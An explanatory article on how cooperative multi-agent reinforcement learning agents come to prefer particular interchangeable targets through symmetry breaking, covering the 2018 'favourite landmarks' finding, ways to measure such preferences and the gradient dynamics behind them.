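# Symmetry breaking and favourite targets in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

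## A shared task with interchangeable targets

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several computer programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to do a task together. They all receive the same numerical score, the team reward. In some of these tasks the agents have to divide up, or agree on, targets that are interchangeable, meaning that swapping two of them doesn't change the reward the team can get. After training, though, an agent often goes to one target, its favourite, far more often than the task warrants. Researchers call the underlying process symmetry breaking. Learning settles on one of several equally good arrangements, and so treats equivalent agents or targets differently.

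An agent has a favourite target, in this sense, if it ends up at that target more often than at the others when the trained agents are run for a few thousand rounds. The best-known case comes from *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018), which describes "favorite landmarks" and measures them purely as shares of rounds. The word "favourite" does not imply that the program has wishes or feelings, and neither do "prefers" and "chooses", which are hard to avoid in this field.

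### One reward for several learners

In single-agent reinforcement learning, the agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and performs an action, after which the surroundings change and the agent receives a reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. The policy is now usually a neural network, so the algorithm changes the network's weights, which start out more or less random. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the aim is a high total reward over the episode rather than a high reward at any single step.

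In the multi-agent loop described in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026), the agents normally act at the same moment, so none can wait to see what the others do. The next state and the reward both depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions. The task is fully cooperative when every agent gets the same reward. Even then, each agent acts only on its own observations (Amato, 2024, *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*).

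Joint training, in which all the agents learn at once, brings two complications. The first is assigning credit for the team reward. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of two agents gathering resources on a grid. One agent walks away from a resource just as the other picks one up. The team reward rises, and the learning algorithm may strengthen the first agent's tendency to walk away. The second complication is that the best action for one agent depends on the policies of the others, which are also changing. Each agent therefore learns to work with its particular partners as they behave at that stage of training.

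### Three agents and three landmarks

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard task with interchangeable targets, called cooperative navigation. Agents move around a two-dimensional world and must work together to cover all of its landmarks. The agents take up space and are penalized for colliding with one another.

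Matiisen and colleagues used three agents and three landmarks, with episodes of 25 steps. At each step, an agent receives 14 numbers: two for its own velocity, two for its own position, six for the positions of the landmarks relative to itself, and four for the relative positions of the other two agents. It outputs five numbers, four for accelerating in the four directions and one dummy for doing nothing. None of these outputs carries a message to the other agents.

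The reward at each step depends on how far each landmark is from its nearest agent. With d_ij for the distance from landmark i to agent j, and c for the number of collisions, it is

r = −Σ_i min_j d_ij − c

The 2018 paper prints the formula without the first minus sign, but it describes the reward as encouraging agents to be close to landmarks, so the distances must lower the reward. For each landmark, the minimum picks out the distance to the nearest agent, regardless of which agent that is.

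Three agents can do the job perfectly with any of 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 assignments, since the first agent can take any of the three landmarks, the second either of the remaining two, and the third the one that is left. Four agents and four landmarks would have 24 assignments.

These six assignments are equally good as standing rules, such as "agent 1 always takes landmark 1". Within one episode, some usually involve less travel than others, because the agents and landmarks start in new places each time. A team that divided the landmarks afresh by distance in every episode would have no favourites. "Landmark 1" is whichever landmark has its coordinates first in the list of inputs, so an agent with a favourite has tied its behaviour to a slot in that list, not to a place.

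### Covering and converging

The landmark task is a coverage task: the agents must end at different targets. In a convergence task they must all choose the same one. The contrast is easiest to see with two agents, two targets A and B, and a single simultaneous choice. The coverage version is the XOR game (after the logical operation "exclusive or") that Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analysed. Its entries are the team reward:

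| Coverage | Agent 2 takes A | Agent 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 takes B | 1 | 0 |

The convergence version moves the ones to the other diagonal:

| Convergence | Agent 2 takes A | Agent 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes A | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 takes B | 0 | 1 |

The exact payoffs vary between papers. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel et al., 2025) uses a convergence game that pays +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and illustrates it with two chess players, one offering a handshake and the other a fist bump. Either greeting would work if both players used it.

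Each table has two best outcomes, and the payoffs favour neither. Swapping the names A and B for agent 2 but not agent 1 turns one table into the other. For two agents with entirely separate policies, learning to cover both targets and learning to converge on one are therefore the same problem. This is no longer true if the agents share a policy or if there are more than two of them. With three agents and three targets, for example, six of the 27 joint choices cover all the targets, and only three put every agent at the same one.

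### What a symmetry is, and which symmetry breaks

A symmetry of a task is a relabelling that leaves the task as it was. Muglich and colleagues give the formal version. Take a relabelling φ of the states, actions and observations. It is a symmetry if every transition is as probable after relabelling as before, if the same holds for every observation, and if the reward is unchanged:

R(s′, a) = R(φ(s′), φ(a))

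where a is the joint action and s′ the state it leads to. They add that the definition extends to relabellings of the players. The landmark task has both kinds of symmetry, since one can renumber the landmarks or the agents and the team can earn exactly what it could before.

Applying a symmetry of the task to all of a team's policies produces another team with the same average reward. If sending agent 1 to landmark 1, agent 2 to landmark 2 and agent 3 to landmark 3 is a good rule, so is any other one-to-one assignment of agents to landmarks. The reward therefore doesn't favour any one of these rules. A learning algorithm may still end at one of them, and which one can depend on something as slight as the networks' random initial weights.

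The two small games show that different symmetries can break. Suppose a team has learned the convergence game and both agents always take A. Swapping the agents changes nothing, because they behave alike, but swapping the targets gives a different solution in which both take B. The symmetry between targets has therefore broken, and the whole team has the same favourite.

Suppose a team has learned the coverage game, with agent 1 always at A and agent 2 always at B. The team as a whole has no favourite, since the agents visit both targets in every episode, but counting each agent's visits separately shows that each has its own favourite. The symmetry between agents has broken, because swapping them gives the other solution. Swapping the targets also gives the other solution, and doing both swaps restores the original. The landmark experiment of 2018 found favourites of this sort, a different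 one for each of the three agents.

This difference affects agent design because agents that behave identically can solve a convergence task, but in a coverage task something has to make them behave differently.

### One network or several

The simplest way to let agents behave differently is to give each one its own policy network. The alternative is parameter sharing, in which all the agents use copies of a single network trained on everyone's experience. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea to work from 1993 and its use with deep networks to 2017. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the shared network as more data-efficient but not specialised to each agent's role. Separate networks allow more specialisation, but the resources they need grow in proportion to the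 number of agents, and they usually take more training to converge. Maisonhaute and colleagues add that some sharing methods require the agents to be of the same kind.

In the coverage game, sharing has a hard limit, which Fu and colleagues prove in a few lines. Let α be the probability with which the common policy takes A. The two agents draw their actions independently, so the chance that one takes A and the other B is

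α(1 − α) + (1 − α)α = 2α(1 − α)

This expression is largest at α = ½, where it equals 0.5. A shared policy can therefore earn at most half the available reward on average, and only by choosing each target with equal probability. If the shared policy is deterministic, α is 0 or 1, so the agents always collide and the team earns nothing. Separate policies can earn the full reward of 1 by having one agent always take A and the other always take B. In the convergence game, the corresponding expression is α² + (1 − α)², which reaches 1 when the shared policy always takes the same target.

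The proof concerns a game in which the agents observe nothing. But in the landmark task, two agents in different places receive different inputs, so one network can send them in different directions. When the inputs are too similar, designers commonly add an agent identifier, an extra input indicating which agent the network is controlling. This is usually a "one-hot" vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the agent's position. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses an agent identifier in its parameter-sharing methods, which condition one network on the agent's index so that it can learn distinct behaviours.

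In principle an identifier lets a large enough shared network do whatever separate networks can. In practice it helps less than one might expect. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, compared the three arrangements on a coverage game and a convergence game, which they call Specialisation and Synchronisation. With two agents, the less rewarded outcome pays 0.5 here instead of 0. The agents played episodes of ten steps and could observe the previous joint actions. These are the average rewards over ten training runs:

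| Game and team size | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared network with identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, 2 agents | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Coverage, 16 agents | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Convergence, 2 agents | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Convergence, 16 agents | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

With two agents, the shared network earned exactly the payoff for identical choices in the coverage game and a perfect score in the convergence game. Separate networks did about equally well on both, as expected from the relabelling argument. With sixteen agents, separate networks were still the best of the three at covering but had become almost useless at converging. Adding the identifier improved the shared network's coverage at both sizes and somewhat worsened its convergence, but its coverage remained well below that of separate networks. These are small, abstract games trained with a basic algorithm,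 so the numbers do not carry over to landmarks. The results do show that the choice of architecture can determine which kind of agreement a team learns.

### A critic that receives everyone's actions

Designers also choose how much information to use in training. Maisonhaute and colleagues treat this choice as a separate part of any system's design and distinguish three modes: central information throughout, local information throughout, and central information during training but local information when the agents act. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the last, centralised training with decentralised execution, as the dominant approach to cooperative tasks.

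Multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG) is an early example and the method used in the 2018 landmark experiment. Lowe and colleagues gave each agent two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the agent's policy and receives only that agent's observation. The critic estimates how much reward will follow. It receives all the agents' actions and, in the simplest case, all their observations.

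During training, the agents act with some random noise added for exploration, and a memory stores each agent's observations, actions and rewards. The algorithm repeatedly draws a batch of these records and moves each critic's estimate closer to the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. It then adjusts each actor to raise the critic's estimate for that actor's action combined with the other agents' recorded actions.

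Giving the critic all the information is meant to stabilise learning. To a single agent, the environment seems to change whenever its partners' policies change. But given every agent's action, the probability of each next state no longer depends on the policies that produced those actions. Amato stresses that a centralised critic still estimates the value of the agents' separate current policies, not a central plan. In MADDPG, the estimated value of sending agent 1 to a given landmark therefore depends on where agents 2 and 3 have tended to go.

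Amato also notes that MADDPG is no longer widely used, although other methods use its centralised critic extensively. The critic is not used after training, so each agent in the landmark task then has only its 14 numbers and its own fixed weights, and any division of the landmarks has to come from those. Lowe and colleagues wrote that their agents learn to infer which landmark they must cover. The favourite landmarks found a year later suggest that much of the division was settled before an episode began.

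## How favourite landmarks were found and how a preference is measured

Matiisen and colleagues discovered favourite landmarks by accident while testing whether an agent's network contains information about where its partners are heading. They tried to predict each partner's final landmark from the activity inside the network. Some partners were far too easy to predict because they went to the same landmark in nearly every episode, so a predictor could score well by always giving the same answer.

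### Training and recording

The experiment used Lowe and colleagues' training scheme and MADDPG's default settings. According to Matiisen and colleagues, an agent's actor network multiplies the 14 observed numbers by a 14 × 128 grid of learned weights, adds 128 learned constants and sets any negative results to zero to produce the first hidden layer. A similar step with a 128 × 128 grid produces the second hidden layer, from which the network computes its five action numbers. The network has no memory, so it uses only the current observation.

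Training lasted 100,000 episodes, by which point learning had roughly converged. The researchers then froze the networks' weights and ran 4,000 test episodes, recording every observation, hidden-layer value and action. They did this for five training runs with different random seeds. Because the weights were frozen, a preference that appears in the test episodes is a stable feature of the trained networks.

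The preprint's reward formula is missing a minus sign. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) independently supports including it, describing the same task's reward as including the "summed negative minimum distance".

In a longer version of the study, published in the journal *Stats* at the end of 2022, Matiisen and colleagues report that the teams covered all three landmarks in 55.2% of test episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points across the five runs. In the other episodes, usually one agent failed to reach its landmark, and in a few the landmarks lay too close together for three agents to cover them separately.

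They also failed to reproduce the figures published by Lowe and colleagues. Their agents had an average distance of 0.221 and 0.500 collisions, against 1.767 and 0.209 in the 2017 paper. They suggest that the code had changed since publication or that the earlier table contained a mistake. Lowe and colleagues advised them to use the latest code as the baseline. The favourite landmarks were therefore found in teams trained with the later code, and these teams may not match the 2017 teams exactly.

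### The preference table

For one of the five runs, Matiisen and colleagues published the share of episodes in which each agent covered each landmark:

| | At landmark 1 | At landmark 2 | At landmark 3 | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 74% | 25% | 1% | Landmark 1 |
| Agent 2 | 25% | 75% | 0% | Landmark 2 |
| Agent 3 | 1% | 0% | 99% | Landmark 3 |

Agent 3 almost always took landmark 3, while agents 1 and 2 each took one landmark about three times as often as the alternative. If the agents had no favourites, every percentage in the table would be close to 33%. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because with about 1,920 episodes a true share of one third would normally come out within two or three points of 33%.

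The table also shows which of the six possible assignments the team used. Each counted episode had exactly one agent at each landmark, and agent 2 was practically never at landmark 3, nor agent 3 at landmark 2, which leaves only three assignments. In 74% of the counted episodes, each agent took the landmark with its own number. Agents 1 and 2 swapped in 25%, and agents 1 and 3 swapped in the remaining 1%. Agent 3's landmark was therefore almost fixed, while those of agents 1 and 2 varied more. Differences in starting positions may explain the swaps, but Matiisen and colleagues do not report what triggered them.

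The table counts only the episodes in which the team covered all three landmarks with exactly one agent each, which were 48% of episodes in this run. Leaving out the failures can exaggerate a preference. Suppose two agents choose independently between targets A and B, with agent 1 taking A 70% of the time and agent 2 taking B 70% of the time. They cover both targets in 58% of episodes (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and agent 1 takes A in 84% of those episodes.

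Counting only successes can even make an agent with no preference appear to have one. If agent 1 takes A 70% of the time and agent 2 chooses at random, they succeed half the time. In those successes agent 1 is at A 70% of the time, so agent 2 must be at B 70% of the time. The same problem affects the rows for agents 1 and 2 in the landmark table. Once agent 3 has landmark 3, the other two rows must mirror each other, whether both agents have favourites or one of them takes whatever is left.

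The table excludes failed episodes. Whatever happened in those, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in at least 0.99 × 0.48, or about 48%, of all episodes, which is well above a third. For agents 1 and 2, the corresponding minimum is only about 36%. The table alone is therefore much stronger evidence about agent 3 than about the other two. Separating an agent's own preference from its partners' behaviour requires fixing what the partners do, as Matiisen and colleagues did in a further test with fixed-target partners.

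### Predicting where a partner will go

The recordings were originally made to train a linear decoder, or linear probe, a simple model that predicts one piece of information from a network's internal values. For each partner, the decoder multiplies an agent's 128 hidden-layer values by a 128 × 3 grid of weights, adds three constants and converts the results into probabilities for the three landmarks. It is trained to predict which landmark the partner covers at the last step. Matiisen and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each of the 25 time steps, using only episodes in which each of the other agents covered just one landmark.

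A linear decoder is deliberately weak, so it can succeed only if the information is already in a convenient form. The hidden layers are computed from the observation and cannot contain anything new about a partner. If the decoder does better on the hidden layer than on the raw observation, the network must have transformed its input in a way that makes the partner's destination easier to decode.

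In the preprint, the decoder predicted partners' destinations from the first hidden layer with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing among three landmarks. The journal version, which averages over four different splits into training and test episodes, reports 55–80%. Accuracy was lower from the second hidden layer and close to chance from the observations and from the actions. Accuracy was already above chance at the first step, possibly because the nearest landmark is a reasonable guess, and rose during the episode but never reached 100%. The authors point out that an agent only needs to know whether its own landmark will be free, not which partner will take which of the others.

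These figures come from the main decoding test, which the researchers ran on a different team from the one in the preference table. Its agents were trained under a modified scheme that shuffled their order in each episode and so weakened their preferences. Favourites would have made the figures meaningless, because a decoder could ignore the hidden layer and always name the agent's favourite landmark. For the team in the table, always answering "landmark 3" for agent 3 would be right about 99% of the time, and the same method would be right about 74% of the time for agent 1 and 75% for agent 2.

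The appropriate baseline for such a decoder is the accuracy of the best constant answer. A decoder that predicts agent 1's destination with 80% accuracy eliminates 70% of the errors made by a 33% baseline, but less than a quarter of those made by a constant answer that is right 74% of the time.

One of the journal's reviewers called the claim about intentions "a very big claim" and asked for more justification. In reply, Matiisen and colleagues added the repeated splits and a statistical test, and defined an intention narrowly as a plan to cover a specific landmark. The test compares accuracy with 33%, so it does not by itself rule out that leftover preferences contributed to the accuracy. They acknowledge that such preferences could explain why decoders given the observations and actions scored slightly differently from chance. The much higher scores from the first hidden layer are harder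 to explain this way, because every decoder could equally well give the same answer each time, whatever its input.

Another way to avoid the problem is to assign the destinations. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent? (Part 1)* describes an experiment on a 9 × 7 grid in which each of two agents receives a private goal at the start of every episode. The agents learned through a version of multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), a newer method than MADDPG. The F1 score for predicting the partner's goal, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.344, which is chance level, to 0.903 by step five. The goal became easier to predict as the partner moved, which a fixed habit would not easily explain.

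Adding the decoder's pattern for a particular goal to the agent's internal values did not change its longer-term behaviour. A network can contain information that the policy does not rely on, at least in the form the decoder finds. The two agents also shared one network, which the write-up describes as a serious confound, since an agent's internal values may match its partner's because both use the same weights.

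### Measuring preferences in bits

A preference table for a larger team quickly becomes hard to read. Shannon entropy reduces each row to one number, which measures how unpredictable an agent's destination is. If p_ij is the share of episodes in which agent i ends at landmark j, then

H_i = −Σ_j p_ij log₂ p_ij

where a share of zero contributes nothing. For agent 1, the three terms are

0.74 × 0.43 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.89 bits

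The same calculation gives 0.81 bits for agent 2 and 0.08 bits for agent 3. The entropy ranges from 0, for an agent that always goes to the same landmark, to log₂ 3 (about 1.58 bits), for an agent that visits all three equally often. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of landmarks, which is about 1.9 for agent 1, 1.8 for agent 2 and 1.1 for agent 3.

Low entropy shows that an agent has a favourite, but not that different agents have different ones. Mutual information measures the second property. It is the reduction in uncertainty about the landmark that comes from knowing which agent went there. With N agents counted equally often,

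I = H(average row) − (1/N) Σ_i H_i

The average row of the landmark table is one third for each landmark, because every counted episode covers all of them, so its entropy is the maximum of 1.58 bits. The three agents' entropies average 0.59 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.99 bits. Knowing the agent's number removes roughly 63% of the uncertainty about its landmark.

The convergence task shows why both measures are useful. If all the agents always choose target A, each has an entropy of zero, the strongest possible preference. The mutual information is also zero, because knowing an agent's identity doesn't help predict its target. In a coverage task with as many agents as targets, if only complete coverage is counted, the agents' choices, averaged together, are always spread evenly across the targets, so the mutual information equals the maximum entropy minus the agents' average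 entropy.

The table's 48% condition also applies to both measures, so they too may overstate the preferences. They depend only on where each agent finishes, whereas some measures borrowed from physics use whole trajectories.

### Why averages over runs can hide preferences

Researchers usually train a team several times and average the results. This is sensible for success rates, but it can hide the effect in preference tables. Suppose each of six training runs settles on a different one of the six assignments, and each team follows its own assignment in every episode. The mutual information is then 1.58 bits in every run. But each agent visits each landmark in two of the six runs, so every entry in the averaged table is 33% and the mutual information is zero.

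A less extreme mixture has the same effect to a smaller degree, because the entropy of an averaged row is never lower than the average of the separate entropies. Calculating entropy and mutual information within each run and then averaging the results avoids this problem. Renumbering the landmarks changes neither measure, so runs with different favourites can still have the same score.

The averaged table is still useful for checking whether the agents and landmarks are interchangeable in the task and the code. If they are, the table should be flat given enough runs. If agent 3 preferred landmark 3 in most of a hundred runs, that would suggest that something in the set-up favoured that pairing. Sharp preferences within runs and a flat average across runs are together the signature of symmetry breaking. Five runs are too few to check the average properly. Matiisen and colleagues printed the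 table for only one of their five runs, commenting that a similar pattern occurred in all of them, so the figure of 0.99 bits describes a single team.

Roles can move between agents in the same way. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained teams of five physically identical players in simulated soccer. Agent 3 became a goalkeeper and stayed in its own goal area in a version without kicking, while agent 5 was the goalkeeper in a version with kicking. Averaging each agent's behaviour across the two versions would make agents 3 and 5 both look like part-time goalkeepers.

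### Comparing policies instead of destinations

A preference table reflects both an agent's policy and its circumstances. If an agent always started next to landmark 1, it might usually end there even if it had the same policy as every other agent. Several recent measures deal with this by comparing what different agents would do given the same observation.

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2025), in *System Neural Diversity*, define the behavioural distance between two agents this way. They collect observations from runs of the trained team, feed each observation to both policies, and measure how far apart the resulting action distributions are. For the last step they use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least cost of moving the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. When both policies give a single definite action, as MADDPG's do in testing, this is simply the distance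 between the two actions. System Neural Diversity (SND) is the average over all pairs of agents. In the notation of *Graph-SND* (2026), with d(i, j) for the distance between agents i and j in a team of n,

SND = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} d(i, j)

The measure is zero if the policies are identical and does not grow just because a team has more members. It falls as more agents adopt the same behaviour. An older alternative, Hierarchic Social Entropy, groups agents whose behaviour differs by less than a threshold, calculates the entropy of the group sizes, and adds up the results over all thresholds. That entropy describes how the agents divide into behavioural groups, so it cannot be compared with the 0.89 bits for agent 1's landmarks.

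SND and mutual information can disagree. If two agents move at different speeds but choose their landmarks identically, SND is positive and mutual information is zero. The opposite can happen when a shared network receives an agent identifier. If the identifier counts as part of the observation, the two agents' policies are the same function, so the distance between their policies is zero even if the identifier leads them to different landmarks. Bettini and colleagues restrict their measure to agents with separate policies. SND also depends on the scale of the actions and doesn't show which target an agent prefers. The preference table is therefore a more direct way to detect favourites, while SND is better for showing that the difference lies in the policies.

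Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish five ways agents can differ: in their observations, how they respond to the environment, how they affect it, their rewards and their policies. For each kind, they average the difference between two agents over the situations that occur in training. They tested the method in a landmark task with two groups of two agents, where they introduced differences in maximum speed, assigned landmarks and other properties. The method identified which agents belonged together. They also measured policy distance after 500 and 1,500 training updates to follow how the agents' policies diverged.

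A favourite landmark counts as a policy difference because the three agents in the 2018 task have the same abilities and the same reward. However, the formal definitions don't fully support this classification. Read literally, they imply that two agents differ in observation if the same state of the world gives them different inputs. Each landmark agent receives its own position, so the agents' inputs would differ in almost any state.

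Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this problem by relabelling everything together. When they exchange two agents, they can also exchange the agents' positions, observations and actions. They call such a relabelling g a policy-evaluation symmetry if, for every possible team policy π,

E(g · π) = g · E(π)

E(π) lists the rewards each agent can expect from each situation onwards. The equation means that relabelling a policy and then evaluating it gives the same result as evaluating the policy and then relabelling its values. Two agents are of the same structural type if some symmetry of this kind maps one to the other.

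Agents that share a reward are not necessarily the same type. Wang and Lawry give a one-step game in which both agents' reward is simply agent 1's action, 0 or 1. The agents always earn the same, but only agent 1's policy matters, so they are not interchangeable. In the landmark task, swapping any two agents changes nothing, so all three should count as one type. This application is informal because the theory covers finite games and the task has continuous positions. The agents' favourite landmarks do not affect the classification, since it depends on all possible policies rather than the one they learned.

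In the 2018 result, the task has one structural type of agent, but the learned team is not symmetric. Exchanging agents 1 and 2 would change the preference table drastically, but if landmarks 1 and 2 are also exchanged, no entry changes by more than one point. The same double exchange for agents 1 and 3 does not restore the table, because agent 3's preference is much stronger. Learning therefore broke some of the task's symmetries and, as far as the table shows, left at least one roughly intact. Wang and Lawry's classification is all-or-nothing, so measures such as entropy or SND are still needed to measure how strong a preference is.

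### Evidence from newer training methods

The original result comes from one small task and an algorithm that researchers now seldom use. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that their findings about intentions depend more on using neural networks than on the training method, but they tested only variants of MADDPG. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the preference table with a newer method.

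The closest results, on the division of roles, come from Hu and colleagues, who combined their approach with MAPPO and trained teams in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of combat tasks. Even in teams of nominally identical units, the agents took on separate roles. This makes it less likely that equivalent agents need MADDPG to develop different behaviour. It does not show that a MAPPO team would form favourite landmarks, because combat roles are not interchangeable targets.

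The soccer goalkeepers seem closer to having a favourite place. Bettini and colleagues tested the non-kicking goalkeeper's policy from its teammates' positions and found that it still tended to move towards its own goal. But their training method forced the team to diversify by holding the differences between players at a chosen level. When they let the players differ without limit, the five-player teams became too diverse and failed at the task.

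*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that used the 2018 arrangement of three agents and three landmarks but created a favourite on purpose. An extra reward drew one agent towards a predetermined landmark, such as the first in its list of inputs, wherever that landmark appeared. Matiisen and colleagues found the same kind of preference for a position in the list, but their agents acquired it from a team reward that favoured no landmark.

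## How learning turns a small difference into a fixed preference

A team reward that favours no target can still push an agent towards one, because the reward an agent can expect at a target depends on where its partner tends to go. One can calculate this push exactly in the coverage game with two agents and two targets, where the team receives a reward of 1 if the agents choose different targets and 0 if they choose the same one.

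### The slope of the reward

Give each agent its own policy with one adjustable number, θ. Agent i picks target A with probability

p_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ_i))

which is the logistic function. At θ = 0 the agent picks each target half the time. Positive values favour A, negative values favour B, and no finite value makes the choice certain. The expected reward is the combined chance of the two successful outcomes:

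J = p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ = ½ − 2(p₁ − ½)(p₂ − ½)

The second form is a rearrangement of the first. The team earns more than ½ on average if one agent leans towards A and the other towards B, and less than ½ if both lean the same way.

A policy-gradient method works out how J would change if each parameter rose slightly, and then moves every parameter in the direction that raises J. These slopes together form the gradient. In the coverage game they are

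∂J/∂θ₁ = p₁(1 − p₁)(1 − 2p₂)

∂J/∂θ₂ = p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − 2p₁)

If agent 2 picks A less than half the time, the factor 1 − 2p₂ is positive and agent 1 moves towards A. If agent 2 picks A exactly half the time, both targets are worth ½ to agent 1, so agent 1's slope is zero. The whole gradient is therefore zero at p₁ = p₂ = ½, where both agents choose at random.

For small θ, p_i is approximately ½ + θ_i/4, so the two slopes become −θ₂/8 and −θ₁/8. Subtracting one from the other, and then adding them, gives

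d(θ₁ − θ₂)/dt = +(θ₁ − θ₂)/8

d(θ₁ + θ₂)/dt = −(θ₁ + θ₂)/8

where t is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, the size of the step the algorithm takes along the gradient. If both agents lean towards A, each does better by moving away from it, and the shared lean fades. If one leans towards A more than the other does, the gap between them widens. The point is a saddle, shaped like a mountain pass. The reward falls if the agents' parameters move off it together and rises if they move apart.

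### From 0.01 to a favourite target

With a learning rate of 1, each update multiplies the difference θ₁ − θ₂ by 1.125 and the sum θ₁ + θ₂ by 0.875. In this linear approximation, a difference of 0.01 grows to 1 in about 39 updates (ln 100 / ln 1.125), while a sum of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.00005.

The approximation fails once the agents have clear preferences. Using the exact slopes, and starting from θ₁ = 0.005 and θ₂ = −0.005, the game develops like this:

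| Updates | Agent 1 picks A | Agent 2 picks A | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.500 |
| 20 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0.500 |
| 40 | 63% | 37% | 0.534 |
| 60 | 90% | 10% | 0.823 |
| 80 | 96% | 4% | 0.926 |

The reward hardly changes during the first 40 updates, although the agents are already separating. It then improves fairly suddenly, but by that time the assignment is settled, so someone watching only the reward would miss the separation.

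The exact slopes also give a formula for the difference that holds everywhere, including far from the saddle:

d(θ₁ − θ₂)/dt = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − J)

The factor 1 − J is the probability that the agents collide at the same target. As long as their preferences differ and they sometimes collide, the difference keeps growing, though more slowly as collisions become rare. Its sign never changes, so the agent that starts with the higher θ gets target A, even if the starting values are only 0.005 and −0.005. Swapping the starting values would swap the agents' targets and leave every reward in the table the same.

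The result is arbitrary but stable. Suppose agent 2 has settled on B and still goes to A by mistake in 10% of episodes. Then 1 − 2p₂ is 0.8, and agent 1's slope still points towards A. It would reverse only if agent 2 went to A more than half the time.

If the two parameters are exactly equal and the algorithm uses the exact gradient, they stay equal and both return to zero. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) points out that agents that share one deterministic policy and receive identical observations also stay identical, because every update changes them the same way.

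### Accidents during training

In practice, algorithms estimate the gradient from episodes the agents have played. The simplest estimator makes each action more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. A collision earns no reward, so it leaves both parameters unchanged. Near the saddle, a success with agent 1 at A and agent 2 at B raises θ₁ by half the learning rate and lowers θ₂ by the same amount, and a success with the targets swapped does the reverse.

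With a learning rate of 0.01, one success therefore shifts the difference by 0.01, as much as the starting difference in the table. The first few successes can easily cancel or reverse that starting difference. They can also separate agents that start equal, provided each has its own parameters. The average of these shifts over many possible episodes matches the exact formula, but in any single training run the assignment depends on what happens by chance early on.

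Fu and colleagues give a more general argument for the same game. They conclude that separate policies can learn an optimal solution, because earlier results show that noisy gradient methods escape saddle points under mild assumptions. They add that the initial policies can strongly affect which of the two solutions a team reaches. They also trained separate policies on a version with four agents and four targets, where 24 of the 256 joint choices earn the reward. The agents always converged to one of these 24 assignments and chose it without randomness.

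More targets make the separation slower if the reward is all-or-nothing. In a game with three agents and three targets, suppose the reward is 1 only when the agents cover all three targets, and each agent has one parameter per target. A similar calculation gives a growth rate of 1/27 for differences between agents. With one parameter per target, the two-target game has a rate of 1/4, twice the earlier figure because each update moves two parameters in opposite directions. At a learning rate of 1, a difference takes about 127 updates to grow from 0.01 to 1 with three targets, and 21 with two. Random choices cover all three targets in only six of 27 cases, so there is less reward to learn from. The landmark task also rewards partial coverage, so these rates do not apply to it directly.

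### Drifting to the same target

In the convergence game, the team earns 1 when the agents match, so the expected reward is

J = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = ½ + 2(p₁ − ½)(p₂ − ½)

The only change is the sign of the slopes, which near p₁ = p₂ = ½ are now +θ₂/8 and +θ₁/8. The sum θ₁ + θ₂ therefore grows at rate 1/8, while the difference shrinks at the same rate. Both agents drift to A if the sum starts slightly positive, and to B if it starts slightly negative. An agent that starts with a small preference for B will switch to A if its partner starts with a stronger preference for A.

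### When an entropy bonus preserves the symmetry

Designers often add an entropy bonus to the reward to keep agents exploring. Learning then maximises J + τ(H₁ + H₂), where τ is the weight of the bonus and H_i is the entropy of agent i's choice, calculated here with natural logarithms instead of base 2. The slope of H_i is approximately −θ_i/4 near the saddle, so the bonus pulls each agent back towards choosing at random. In the coverage game the difference now follows

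d(θ₁ − θ₂)/dt = (1/8 − τ/4)(θ₁ − θ₂)

If τ is greater than ½, the difference shrinks and the symmetry remains. At a more usual weight of τ = 0.01, the growth rate only falls from 0.125 to 0.1225, and the difference takes about 40 updates instead of 39 to reach 1. The convergence game has the same threshold, since reversing the sign of θ₂ turns one calculation into the other.

Preferences weaken smoothly as the bonus approaches the threshold. If the bonus stays on throughout training, each agent eventually picks its favourite about 98% of the time at τ = 0.25, 86% at 0.4, 76% at 0.45 and 50% at 0.5. In the coverage game, the team loses half the available reward if the symmetry is preserved, as it does when the agents share a policy.

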